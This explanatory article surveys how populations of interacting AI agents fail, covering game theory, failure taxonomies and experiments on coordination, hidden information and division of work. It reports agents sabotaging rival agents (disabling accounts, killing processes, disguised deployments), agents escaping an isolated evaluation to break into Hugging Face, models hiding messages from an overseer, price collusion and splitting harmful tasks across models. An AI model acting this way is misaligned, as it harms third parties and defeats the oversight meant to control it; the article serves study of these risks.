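# How Populations of Interacting Language-Model Agents May Fail: Forecasts and Early Tests

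## Agent populations, the games they play and the kinds of test

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, over many steps, to reach a goal someone has given it. Programmers use agents to write and submit code, firms use them to answer customers, and some private users have them do errands online. These agents increasingly work alongside other agents in shared codebases, in markets and on the same networks. Researchers have forecast that groups of agents will fail in ways that testing a single agent does not reveal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts the expected failures into miscoordination between agents that share a goal, conflict between agents that do not, and collusion between agents that ought to compete.

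Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment modelled on a clash between agents in real use. Researchers at the company, which makes the Claude models, started three copies of one model, each on its own virtual machine, and told each to move the same Python backend (the server side of an application) to a different programming language. Each task was an ordinary programming job on its own, and the agents began with no information about one another. Over the next four hours, they treated one another's changes as deliberate obstruction. They disabled each other's user accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed competing processes, and deployed code disguised as a rival's. In some runs they later cleaned up, apologised in commit messages and asked for a human to step in.

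### Who runs the agents, and on which models

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), defines a multi-agent system as two or more agents that can affect one another's actions or knowledge. They can do this, for example, by sending messages or by reading and writing the same file. This broad definition covers two quite different arrangements.

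In an orchestrated system, one operator runs several agents on one task, usually with one agent assigning work to the others. Coding tools do this when a main agent splits up a job and starts worker agents on the pieces. The main agent uses a worker much like any other tool, sending it a prompt and getting back a result. Anthropic finds that agents work together efficiently this way but struggle when they must interact as long-lived peers with separate goals and no clear hierarchy.

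An agent population consists of many agents whose actions affect one another, often with different owners and no common controller. The three Claude copies were a tiny population. One laboratory had started all three, but each followed its own instruction and none had authority over the others.

The difference between a population and an orchestrated system matters mostly for who can intervene. Whoever runs an orchestrated system can read every log, rewrite every prompt and stop the run. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by this kind of control into three tiers: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share agreed rules, or the agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. These tiers do not match the distinction exactly. If two employees of one firm each send an agent into the same codebase, those agents are a population even though the firm could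 switch off both.

Developers can easily run many agents on the same model, and Hammond and colleagues point out that the cost of training it can be spread over millions of running instances. These copies can still have conflicting goals, as the backend case shows, because they take their goals from their instructions. But they respond in similar ways. When Anthropic started 30 agents on one model at the same moment and asked them to build a game, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in a codebase) with the same name. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents have different contexts and do not all run on Claude, though still much less than among people.

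Mixing models can also put people with weaker agents at a disadvantage, which a test with identical copies cannot reveal. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic had Claude agents buy and sell the personal belongings of 69 of its employees over one week in December 2025, without human approval of any deal. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the market whose trades the company honoured. The researchers also ran three parallel markets with the same people and goods. In two of the four markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smallest model, Haiku 4.5, instead. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Participants rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had made them.

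### Coordination, defection and repetition

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It assigns each player a payoff, a number for how good an outcome is for that player. In the tables here, the left player's payoff comes first, and the numbers are only illustrations.

Two drivers approach each other on a road with no rule about sides.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
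|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination game because the players want the same thing and only need to make matching choices. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. "Both left" is one, since a driver who switches to the right alone lowers its payoff from 1 to 0, and "both right" is another for the same reason. In a third, each driver picks a side by tossing a fair coin. Neither driver can gain by changing, because both sides are equally good against someone who chooses by coin toss, but they collide half the time.

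When two agents need to choose the same side, the payoffs are the same whether both choose left or both choose right. They could coordinate by communicating beforehand or following a custom. Two copies of one model might also match by accident, since they tend to make the same choice. That tendency is a handicap when the good outcome requires agents to differ, for instance when each should pick its own branch name or a different bug to fix.

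Suppose now that "both left" gives A a payoff of 2 and B a payoff of 1, and "both right" the reverse. Both drivers still lose from a mismatch, but A prefers that they both choose left and B prefers that they both choose right. Three agents with one backend and three target languages are in roughly that position.

The prisoner's dilemma has a different structure. For example, two agents with different owners might send jobs to the same server, and each can either keep to a modest rate or flood it.

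| | B holds back | B floods |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A floods** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by flooding and 3 by holding back. If B floods, A gets 1 by flooding and 0 by holding back. Flooding is better for A either way, and the same goes for B, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to flood and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they held back. Talking does not help here as it does on the road, because A can promise to hold back, but once B believes the promise, A gains by breaking it.

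Repetition can change this. Let the two agents play the same game round after round, and let a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, say how much a payoff in the next round counts relative to one now. One can read δ as patience or as the chance that there will be a next round at all. Suppose each agent follows the rule "hold back until the other floods, then flood for ever". If both keep to it, each collects

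3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

An agent that breaks the rule gets 5 at once and then 1 in every later round, which comes to 5 + δ / (1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good when

3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

With δ at 0.9, holding back yields 30 and flooding yields 14, so the threat easily deters flooding. With δ at 0.3, holding back yields about 4.3 and flooding about 5.4, so the agent does better to flood. The threat is also credible because "both flood" is an equilibrium of the single round, so once punishment has begun, neither agent gains by stopping alone.

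Milder punishments work only if the agents are more patient. If the agents go back to holding back after one round of mutual flooding, a cheat gains 2 now and loses 2 in the next round, which does not deter cheating if δ is below 1. Two rounds of punishment are enough if δ is at least about 0.62, the point where δ + δ² reaches 1.

The argument fails if both players know which round is the last. Flooding is then the better move in the last round whatever happened earlier, so the threat of retaliation can't deter flooding in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The argument also requires players who can see each other's moves and expect to meet again, and agents often meet neither condition well. Reid and colleagues note that agent identities are transient, which makes deterrents such as dismissal unavailable. An agent whose run ends with its task has little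 future to lose, although its owner may have plenty. A program that sets prices in the same market for months, however, can expect to meet its rivals again, and rival sellers can keep prices high through this kind of threat.

Even where the conditions hold, cooperation is only one possible outcome, because always flooding is also an equilibrium of the repeated game at any δ. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could communicate, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their rewards. Anthropic reports this result in one line, without the payoffs or the number of rounds, so readers can't check it against a threshold like the one above.

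### Four levels of evidence

What researchers know about agents in groups comes from four kinds of source, which gain in realism as they lose in control.

In a controlled game, the researcher sets the payoffs and limits the moves, so they can work out the equilibrium beforehand and measure how far the agents depart from it. They can also change one condition and compare the results. Anthropic ran a pricing game with and without a private channel between the sellers, so the channel is the obvious cause of any difference between the two. Such a game can show that a model has a tendency and what strengthens it, but not that agents in real use ever face those payoffs. Results from famous games such as the prisoner's dilemma are harder to interpret, because a model has probably seen the game many times in its training text and may be repeating the textbook answer.

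A sandbox with tools gives agents real software on isolated machines, as in the backend clash. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, enough to compare models and to show that agents will find and use means of sabotage that nobody listed for them. But the resulting frequencies describe a set-up in which the researchers planted the incompatible goals and the agents had enough access to lock each other out. They don't measure how often real owners create such a clash.

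In open-ended experiments, researchers give agents a broad aim and a place to meet, then record what happens. In one, Anthropic asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a playable fantasy game over 12 hours, with a forum and a shared code repository. Such experiments can reveal behaviour nobody thought to test for, but so much varies at once that the results are hard to explain. *Project Deal* partly avoided this problem by running the same people and goods through four markets, which is impossible in a real market. However, its participants were friendly volunteers from one company, and Anthropic says it did not make the marketplace especially competitive or adversarial.

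Deployment data and incidents come from agents doing actual work, or escaping the bounds of a test. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) compares pull requests, the proposed code changes that a project's maintainers accept or reject, from agents and humans in the same 280 public repositories. The time to a decision varied more between repositories for agents, with a variance 1.76 times that for humans. None of the explanations Russo measured, such as a project's stated rules for agents, accounted for the gap. Field data like this can show what happens and how often, but usually not why.

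Incidents are even weaker evidence of how often failures happen. In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation turned a server meant for installing software into a message board. About 1,200 agents used it, and some 700 of these took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had intended the agents to run in isolation from one another. The incident shows that such failures can happen but not how often, because nobody has published a count of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong. The record also depends on what people notice. Russo recounts that signs of the message board surfaced weeks before anyone understood what they meant.

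A finding at one level therefore does not automatically carry over to the next. Hammond and colleagues asked for studies of how well tests and simulations match real deployments.

### How often agents meet

No good count exists for 2026 of how often agents with different owners meet. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, gives the closest picture of ordinary use. In late April 59% used agents at work, up from 31% a year earlier. Asked about their current workflows, 69% reported a single agent, 17% several specialised agents and 16% overlapping or coordinated ones. These answers describe people's own set-ups, and the set-ups with several agents are mostly orchestrated systems. A respondent with one agent may still be sending it into a codebase where many other people's agents work.

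Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and describe multi-agent coordination by design as "rare" in mid-2026, apart from the worker agents inside coding tools. But they found that agents acting for different people in one organisation may interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases. Their evidence comes from conversations, so they cannot give a percentage.

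Some data exist on how often different agent products work in the same codebase. Russo used a dataset of 930,292 agent pull requests in 116,211 public repositories. Only 1.7% of those repositories had received pull requests from two or more of the five agent products the dataset tracks. The share was 8.3% among repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity), and 31.2% among the popular repositories that also had at least 20 agent pull requests. In about half of the popular repositories with several products, pull requests from different agents fell within seven days of each other. The data for popular repositories end in July 2025, before much of the growth that Stack Overflow measured. They also don't capture cases where two copies of the same product work for different owners. Russo found only two cases in which one agent acted directly on another's work. He treats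 this as a lower bound because three of the five products act through their user's account and so look like a person.

Buying and selling by agents is further behind. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026), a post by an IT services company, calls systems in which agents complete purchases "not practical yet", in part because people do not trust agents with money. The post then presents Cognizant's own remedy, so the company has some interest in the diagnosis. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, October 2026) reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how to represent a client without crushing the other side, before letting its own agents haggle for users.

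## What the taxonomies predict

Hammond and colleagues published their taxonomy through the Cooperative AI Foundation in February 2025. They distinguish miscoordination, conflict and collusion by whether the agents share a goal and whether the people who deployed them want them to cooperate.

### Three failures and seven risk factors

In this taxonomy, agents miscoordinate to the extent that they fall short of the best result for their shared goal. Two agents that each want to win the same prize have similar goals but not a shared one, so their failures don't count as miscoordination. As an example, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, while two copies without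 this training failed in 2 of 40. Each trained model was following the rules it had learned, so testing either one alone would probably have revealed no problem. The researchers created the mismatch on purpose, so the experiment can't show how often one would arise by itself.

Conflict covers any outcome that could have been better for at least one agent without being worse for another. That includes wars and lawsuits, but also much smaller things. For example, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can choose later. If every diner's assistant did this, most diners would find no table.

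Collusion harms a third party, such as a customer or an overseer. Motwani and colleagues (2024) tested whether one model could hide a message in ordinary-looking text for a second model to read without an overseer noticing. GPT-4 got its messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 18% of the time. The researchers had told the models to hide messages, so these figures measure how well the models can do it, not how likely they are to try.

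Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors, conditions that can bring about these failures largely regardless of what the agents want.

Information asymmetries let an agent profit from what others do not know. In one simulation, a trading program trained only to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark and so mislead other traders about the state of the market.

Network effects are changes in a group that come from how its members are connected. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and checked after each rewrite whether the model could still answer factual questions about the original. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Someone checking a single rewrite could easily miss the loss, which was roughly 6% per rewrite.

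Selection pressures act over a longer period, as developers and users keep the agents that do well and drop the rest. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a repeated game in which cooperating meant giving up resources, and passed each generation's successful strategies on to the next. Groups of Claude agents kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, but cooperation among GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined.

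Destabilising dynamics occur when agents keep adjusting to one another and each adjustment amplifies the next. In 2011 two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other's prices until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million.

Commitment and trust can help or harm. An agent that can bind itself to a promise is easier to make deals with, but it can also bind itself to a threat. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, for example, was designed to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders could no longer act, which left little room for correcting a mistake.

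Multi-agent security covers attacks that exploit the presence of several agents. For example, a person can give the difficult but harmless parts of a harmful job to a strong model with safeguards and the easy but harmful parts to a weak model without them.

Emergent agency, the most speculative of the seven factors, means that a group has goals or abilities that no member has. Separate systems for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and synthesising chemicals might together design dangerous compounds. Hammond and colleagues gave this factor no case study because they knew of no example among advanced agents. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is an obvious candidate for one.

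The Cooperative AI Foundation wrote in *New Report*, a notice that accompanied the taxonomy, that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. The taxonomy was therefore mainly a forecast based on small experiments, older software and comparisons with human institutions.

### The forerunners of 2020

Much of the forecast goes back to two works from 2020. In one of them, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES), Andrew Critch and David Krueger classified research problems by how many people or institutions delegate a task and how many AI systems receive it. They argued that most safety research dealt with one person and one system, and that solving this simplest case would not remove the problems posed by a world with many of both.

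Allan Dafoe and seven co-authors, most of them at DeepMind, published *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* later that year. They named four things agents would need to cooperate: understanding of others, communication, the ability to make commitments, and institutions such as norms and rules. Three of the eight, Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and Kate Larson, also worked on the 2025 taxonomy.

Hammond and colleagues cite both works for the claim that agents can come into conflict even if each is faithful to its owner. Unlike the cooperative AI agenda, they give full weight to unwanted cooperation and focus more on how failures come about than on which skills would prevent them. They also look for examples "at a more modest scale" than ARCHES, which is concerned with human extinction.

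### One incident under five schemes

Other researchers divide the field differently. An incident that Reid and colleagues describe is a good test of the differences. In a public experiment, several agents shared a file system. One hallucinated a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as evidence that a real list had existed and had recently become corrupted. All of them stopped their other work to try to recover it, although people told them repeatedly that there had never been a list.

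The case best matches error propagation, one of the network effects in Hammond and colleagues' taxonomy, which deals with failures of incompetence under its risk factors. The case resembles miscoordination in that the agents were working together, but they coordinated rather well, on a pointless task.

MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, is based on records of actual runs. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) began with 150 traces (complete logs of a run) from five frameworks for building teams of agents. The traces averaged over 15,000 lines. Six experts each spent more than 20 hours reading them, without a prepared list of failures, until they found no new types. Three annotators then labelled 15 traces independently, in batches of five, discussing their disagreements and revising the definitions after each batch. They reached a Cohen's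 kappa of 0.88, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

This process produced 14 failure modes in three groups: faults in system design, misalignment between agents, and faults in checking the work. Cemri and colleagues then gave the definitions and some labelled examples to OpenAI's o1 model, which labelled the full dataset of 1,642 traces from seven frameworks.

The kappa of 0.88 is somewhat inflated, since the annotators had just settled the definitions together on similar material. It was still 0.79 on two frameworks they had not used before. The automatic labels are less reliable. o1 found 77% of the failures the human annotators had marked, and about one in six of the failures it reported was not marked by the annotators.

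MAST's list is probably missing some rare failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) labelled 3,211 failed runs and checked how much of its taxonomy smaller samples would have revealed. Fifty runs revealed every broad category but only 81% of the 26 detailed labels, and 200 runs revealed 92%. If the same pattern holds for MAST, its 150 traces were enough to reveal its three groups but too few to reveal every rare mode.

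An annotator using MAST would give the contact-list case several labels, since the second agent made an assumption when it should have asked for clarification, the group abandoned its task, and no agent properly checked whether the list had existed. MAST is of little use for classifying conflict or collusion, because Cemri and colleagues studied orchestrated systems.

Bisconti and colleagues sort failures by scale. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping group, summarises the three levels. At the micro level, one agent's output becomes another's input, and meanings can drift. Coalitions and polarisation appear at the meso level of groups and networks, and cascades appear at the macro level of the whole population. The contact-list case began at the micro level, with one false request, and grew into a small cascade.

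A fourth scheme covers agents that do office work for one company. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, sort 13 risks by what the agents are doing and which of the organisation's requirements they must respect. One of these, "false corroboration from shared provenance", closely fits the contact list case. The other agents treated the file as independent evidence for the list, when the file existed only because of the original hallucination.

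Ma and colleagues also say that before calling something an interaction failure, an observer must find the point where the agents' work met, explain how that contact contributed to the failure, establish that a requirement was broken, and cite the steps in the log. If there is too little evidence to decide, the case stays unassessed.

Reid and colleagues focus mainly on who can intervene. Within each of their three tiers of control, they look for four types of failure: miscoordination, propagation, strategic failures between agents with divergent incentives, and failures of the shared environment or infrastructure. They use the contact list to illustrate propagation within a single organisation. They count the spread of an error as a failure in its own right, whereas Hammond and colleagues treat it as a cause of other failures. Reid and colleagues also group conflict with collusion, because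 both come from agents pursuing different parties' interests.

The choice of scheme affects the remedy. MAST's labels would lead a developer to add a check on whether the list exists. *EAIR* would suggest attaching a source to every claim, so the agents could see that the file and the request had the same origin. Reid and colleagues propose messages in a fixed format, a mix of models, an agent that keeps the others on task, and a way to return to the last good state. Their tiers also determine whether anyone can carry out these remedies. One organisation could have done so here, but if the agents had belonged to four firms, no single firm could have restored the shared files and reset every agent.

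### Why aligning each agent may not be enough

Most work on AI safety concerns the behaviour of a single model. The case for also studying groups is that good behaviour by each agent does not guarantee a good result for all of them. This argument has five premises.

1. An agent is aligned if it does what its principal wants. The principal is the person or organisation it acts for.
2. Principals want different things. A buyer wants a low price and a seller a high one, so an agent that serves either of them faithfully will want what the other's agent does not.
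3. In some situations, each agent's best choice for its own principal leads to a result that is worse for every principal. The prisoner's dilemma over a shared server is one of them.
4. Agents with one principal can fail as well. They may choose different but equally good ways of doing something, or their small errors may add up. If each of 20 agents in a chain passes a message on correctly 98% of the time, and nobody corrects mistakes, it arrives intact only about 67% of the time.
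5. A test or limit that applies to one agent at a time can't catch a problem that exists only in the total. Ma and colleagues give the example of a support agent and a retention agent that each pay a customer compensation within their own limit, while the two payments together exceed the company's cap.

If these premises hold, a developer can align and test every agent separately and still get a group that does harm. Reid and colleagues start from the same position.

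The second and third premises depend heavily on how the first defines "aligned." If it meant giving equal weight to everyone's interests, aligned agents would all have the same goal and no reason to flood the server. But people are unlikely to choose a negotiating agent that cares as much about the other side as about them, so deployed agents will probably be loyal to their owners. Even perfectly impartial agents could choose incompatible plans or pass on errors.

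Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) go further, arguing in *Institutional AI* that individually aligned agents can drift into collusion through interactions that audits of single agents do not reveal. They propose governing the whole system while it runs, with monitoring, explicit rules, rewards and sanctions. "Drift" is slightly misleading because, as they acknowledge, agents that divide up a market may be pursuing their assigned goals successfully. An agent told to maximise a seller's profit is still serving that seller when it keeps prices high, but customers lose.

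The five premises show that such failures are possible, but not how often they happen or whether something else already prevents them.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is that capable agents will avoid failures by bargaining. This argument is convincing for miscoordination. If agents want the same thing and can talk, one can announce what it will do and the others can follow, since none of them has a reason to lie. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models get better at communicating and reasoning about others. The exceptions are cases where agents must act in a split second or where communication requires too many resources.

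Bargaining is less reliable when interests differ and each side has private information. Suppose a seller would accept anything above 4 for an item, and the buyer values it at either 10 or 6 with equal probability. The seller doesn't know which, and can make only one offer. Asking 10 succeeds half the time, for an average gain of 3, while asking 6 always succeeds but gains only 2. The seller therefore does better to ask 10, and half the time misses a deal that would have benefited both. A smarter seller with the same information would make the same choice.

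In this example, a rule fixing the price at 6 would let every worthwhile deal go through. But Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both sides' valuations are private and it is uncertain whether a deal would benefit both, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy.

Unlike people, AI agents could in principle read each other's code, or disclose private information only on the condition that it won't be used against them. Hammond and colleagues think these tools could remove some of the inefficiency, but note that reading code in this way has not yet found practical use.

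Each copy of a model might reason that the others will choose as it does, and so cooperate without bargaining. But copies that choose alike can also all defect, and agents in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma did defect at the same time. Conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, because both come from the agents' incentives.

Another reply is that law and markets already handle such failures. Reid and colleagues partly agree. They write that none of the failures they discuss is entirely new, and that bad-faith bargaining, tacit collusion and the overuse of shared resources all have long histories in human markets. They compare agents crossing organisational boundaries to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine despite involving two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, because a common framework connects them.

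They think the failures now happen faster and on a larger scale, with fewer chances for a person to step in. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, for example, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies found that high-frequency trading programs had not caused the fall but had contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances. Trading could be halted temporarily because stock markets have rules and someone in charge of enforcing them. Most public codebases and networks have nothing comparable for agents, and Reid and colleagues note that identity registers and reputation systems for agents are not yet widely established. Where such institutions exist, they can probably manage many of these failures.

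A more sceptical reply is that these are single-agent faults repeated across several agents. MAST gives this some support, since the most common failure in its data, at 15.7%, is repeating completed steps, which an agent working alone can also do. Cemri and colleagues accept that some failures come from the limits of the models, but argue that organisation matters too, because they improved one system, ChatDev, without changing its model. Clearer roles for the agents raised its success rate by 9.4%, and an added check against the overall goal raised it by 15.6%. These results show that design matters, but not that the faults came from interaction, because such a check might help a single agent just as much.

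Cemri and colleagues also conjecture that better models alone won't remove these failures. They worked mostly with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old, so the conjecture needs testing again.

Teams whose agents belong to different owners offer better evidence against the sceptic. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compared the failures of such teams with MAST's list. Some matched, but others were not on it, such as when one agent has a useful ability that the rest never discover. Three MAST modes, including repeated steps, assume that the agents share one process, so they had no counterpart among these teams' failures.

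Hammond and colleagues exclude from their taxonomy any risk that would arise in essentially the same way with one system. The simplest way to test whether a particular failure belongs in it is to give one agent the whole task and all the information, then see whether it makes the same mistake.

### The forecasts as testable claims

Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues point out that a taxonomy can't show which conditions are enough to cause a failure, or whether the failure appears only in groups above a certain size. Only experiments that vary the conditions can show this. The table below states each forecast so that such an experiment could contradict it. It splits network effects into cascades and correlated failures, and adds conventions, which can form without anyone planning them. A negative result would count against a forecast only for the models and set-up tested, but the same result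 across many set-ups would be good reason to drop the forecast.

| Forecast | Claim | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents that share a goal fail at a task that one agent with the same information and budget can do | The group does at least as well as the single agent |
| Conflict | Agents with different goals reach an outcome worse for them than one they could have agreed on, even when they can talk | They reliably find outcomes that leave no mutual gain unused |
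| Collusion | Competing sellers' agents keep prices above the one-shot Nash price and punish a seller that undercuts | Prices fall to the Nash price, or undercutting brings no retaliation |
| Information asymmetries | Agents miss mutually beneficial deals when valuations are private | They close as many deals as when valuations are public |
| Cascade | An error planted in one agent spreads to others through their messages or shared files | Connected agents make the error no more often than isolated ones |
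| Correlated failure | Isolated agents on one model make the same mistakes more often than isolated agents on different models | Mistakes overlap equally in both groups |
| Selection pressures | Keeping the highest-scoring agents in each generation makes later ones less cooperative | Cooperation holds steady or rises |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that behave steadily in a fixed environment produce runaway swings when they adapt to one another | Swings are no larger than in the fixed environment |
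| Commitment and trust | Agents that can make binding threats extract more from others | Binding threats bring no extra gain |
| Conventions | Agents that meet only in pairs settle on one way of acting that nobody prescribed | Different ways persist, or the winner is simply the model's default |
| Emergent agency | A group pursues an aim, or shows an ability, that no member has | Tests of single members reveal the same aim or ability |
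| Multi-agent security | Agents that each refuse a harmful task, or cannot do it, complete it together | The group also refuses or fails |

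## Miscoordination among agents that share a goal

Suppose two agents work on the same program, each in its own copy. One renames a function and updates every line that calls it. The other adds a feature that calls the function by its old name. Each change passes its own tests, but the combined program crashes. The agents shared the goal of a working program, and nobody could have found the fault by reviewing either agent's work alone.

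This is miscoordination, a failure of the agents' actions to fit together. If one agent had written a function that never worked, the failure would be ordinary incompetence, and a better programmer would have avoided it. Most real failures are harder to sort, and there the comparison with a single agent helps. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, turned this comparison into a number:

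tax = score of one agent with all the facts − score of two agents with half the facts each

The experiment used puzzles that one agent can usually solve, so a low score for a pair suggests a problem with their interaction rather than with the difficulty of the puzzles. The single agent could also revise its answer once, because a pair gets several chances to reconsider as they talk.

In theory, the tax can fall to zero but not below it. A single agent with all the facts could simulate both sides of any conversation between the pair and reach the same answer, so the best possible single agent does at least as well as the best possible pair. Real models fall short of the best possible, and in a few cases the pair beat the single agent.

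Agents that share a goal may fail to coordinate because they follow incompatible conventions, each have information the others lack, or have not agreed on who does what.

### Incompatible conventions

Two agents can describe the same thing in equally valid ways that do not match. If each sees half of a grid, and one counts rows from the top while the other counts from the bottom, "row 2" can mean different rows to each. In the route-finding puzzles that Sun and colleagues used, the grading program tries all sixteen combinations of starting corner, orientation and axis order, so a pair's choice of scheme does not affect its score as long as both agents use the same one.

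The researchers tested 11 models on 32 puzzles, running each puzzle 50 times with two copies of the same model. Every model succeeded less often in pairs than alone, with the largest loss on spatial puzzles, where the agents need a common frame of reference. The loss was smaller on puzzles about relations, where they need to use words and categories in the same way, and smallest on puzzles about satisfying a set of constraints. The weakest models lost about half of their solo success, and the strongest lost less.

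In failed conversations, an agent often stated something that neither half of the puzzle supported, or neither agent asked the other for a missing fact. In other cases, the pair answered before any message had put the two halves together, or the second agent accepted the answer without working it out again. Sun and colleagues added an instruction against each of these four habits, and together the instructions recovered about 38% of the tax, give or take 14 points. The recovery was smallest, at 27%, on spatial puzzles, where mismatched conventions do the most damage.

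These agents worked in pairs on artificial puzzles, and agents in a codebase can often look up the convention in the existing files. Larger groups may also settle on a convention without instruction if they interact for long enough.

### Private information

Social psychologists study groups with a "hidden profile" task, in which the facts everyone knows favour a wrong choice and the facts that show the right one are scattered among the members. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents must choose where to take refuge. All four know that West City lies across a bridge and has hotels with supplies, that East Town lies through a tunnel and offers shelter and volunteers, and that North Hill has only a school with little privacy. They also know that a mudslide has blocked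 the walking trails to North Hill, but that a driveway also leads there. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't.

| Agent | Private fact |
|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the level of the bridge |
| 2 | A dam upstream is about to release water |
| 3 | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel |
| 4 | A massive fire has blocked the supply truck |

On the common facts, West City and East Town both look better than North Hill. The first two private facts together mean that the bridge will probably flood, and the last two mean that the way to the tunnel is probably cut off, which leaves the driveway to North Hill. But an agent that knows about the high river or the release of water from the dam, and not both, sees only a minor worry. Each agent would be sensible to vote for one of the wrong towns, and its instructions give it no sign that the others lack its fact.

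Li and colleagues built 65 tasks of this kind and tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta on them. After discussion, the agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts.

People find these tasks hard too. On three of the tasks, 12.5% of human participants had the right answer before discussion and 38.5% had it afterwards, compared with 60.4% of people who had received every fact. GPT-4.1 agents went from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% with every fact. Discussion therefore closed about 54% of the gap to the accuracy reached with every fact for people, and 31% for the agents.

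To find out where the agents went wrong, Li and colleagues attached everything each agent knew to its first message. On a sample of 18 tasks, this raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 4% to 93% and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 17% to 98%, so the agents could combine the facts once they had them. Telling GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information worked much less well, reaching 47% on three tasks. A fixed procedure raised GPT-4.1 groups from 4% to 80%. Over two rounds, each agent had to state one or two relevant facts and give one reason why the favoured option might be wrong before the group decided. Such a procedure is easiest to impose in an orchestrated system.

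Anthropic ran its own version in August 2026. Groups of four agents discussed two options, such as job candidates or properties, and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, the better option won a majority about 85% of the time with Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and between 17% and 36% of the time with the other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Four agents voting by coin toss would give the better option a majority (at least three votes) 31% of the time, so most of the other Claude models did about as well as chance or worse.

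These percentages apply only to groups whose common knowledge misleads them and don't measure how often that happens. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks that Li and colleagues used, and they deliberately kept only those that GPT-4.1 usually solved with all the facts and usually failed with only some of them. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) gives a real example, the attacks of 11 September 2001, before which several American agencies each held clues to the plot but none assembled the whole picture. The commission that investigated the attacks put much of the blame on resistance to sharing information. The agents in these tests had no such resistance and were free to mention their facts, but often did not.

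### Unclear division of work

Agents need little coordination when a job splits into independent parts. Anthropic gave 45 Mythos Preview agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects, a task in which one agent's miss did not spoil another's work. The swarm found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). Separate agents, each assigned a section of code and unable to talk, found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens. About half of the swarm's finds lay outside the directories assigned to the separate agents, and without those the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The swarm gained mainly from being free to search outside those directories.

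In most software projects the parts depend on one another. The company's swarms of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours on such a project, building a game that had to be text-based and playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine. The researchers used five models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview) and three prompts. The first prompt told the agents to form teams, the second prescribed the teams, such as programming or play testing, and the third made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it.

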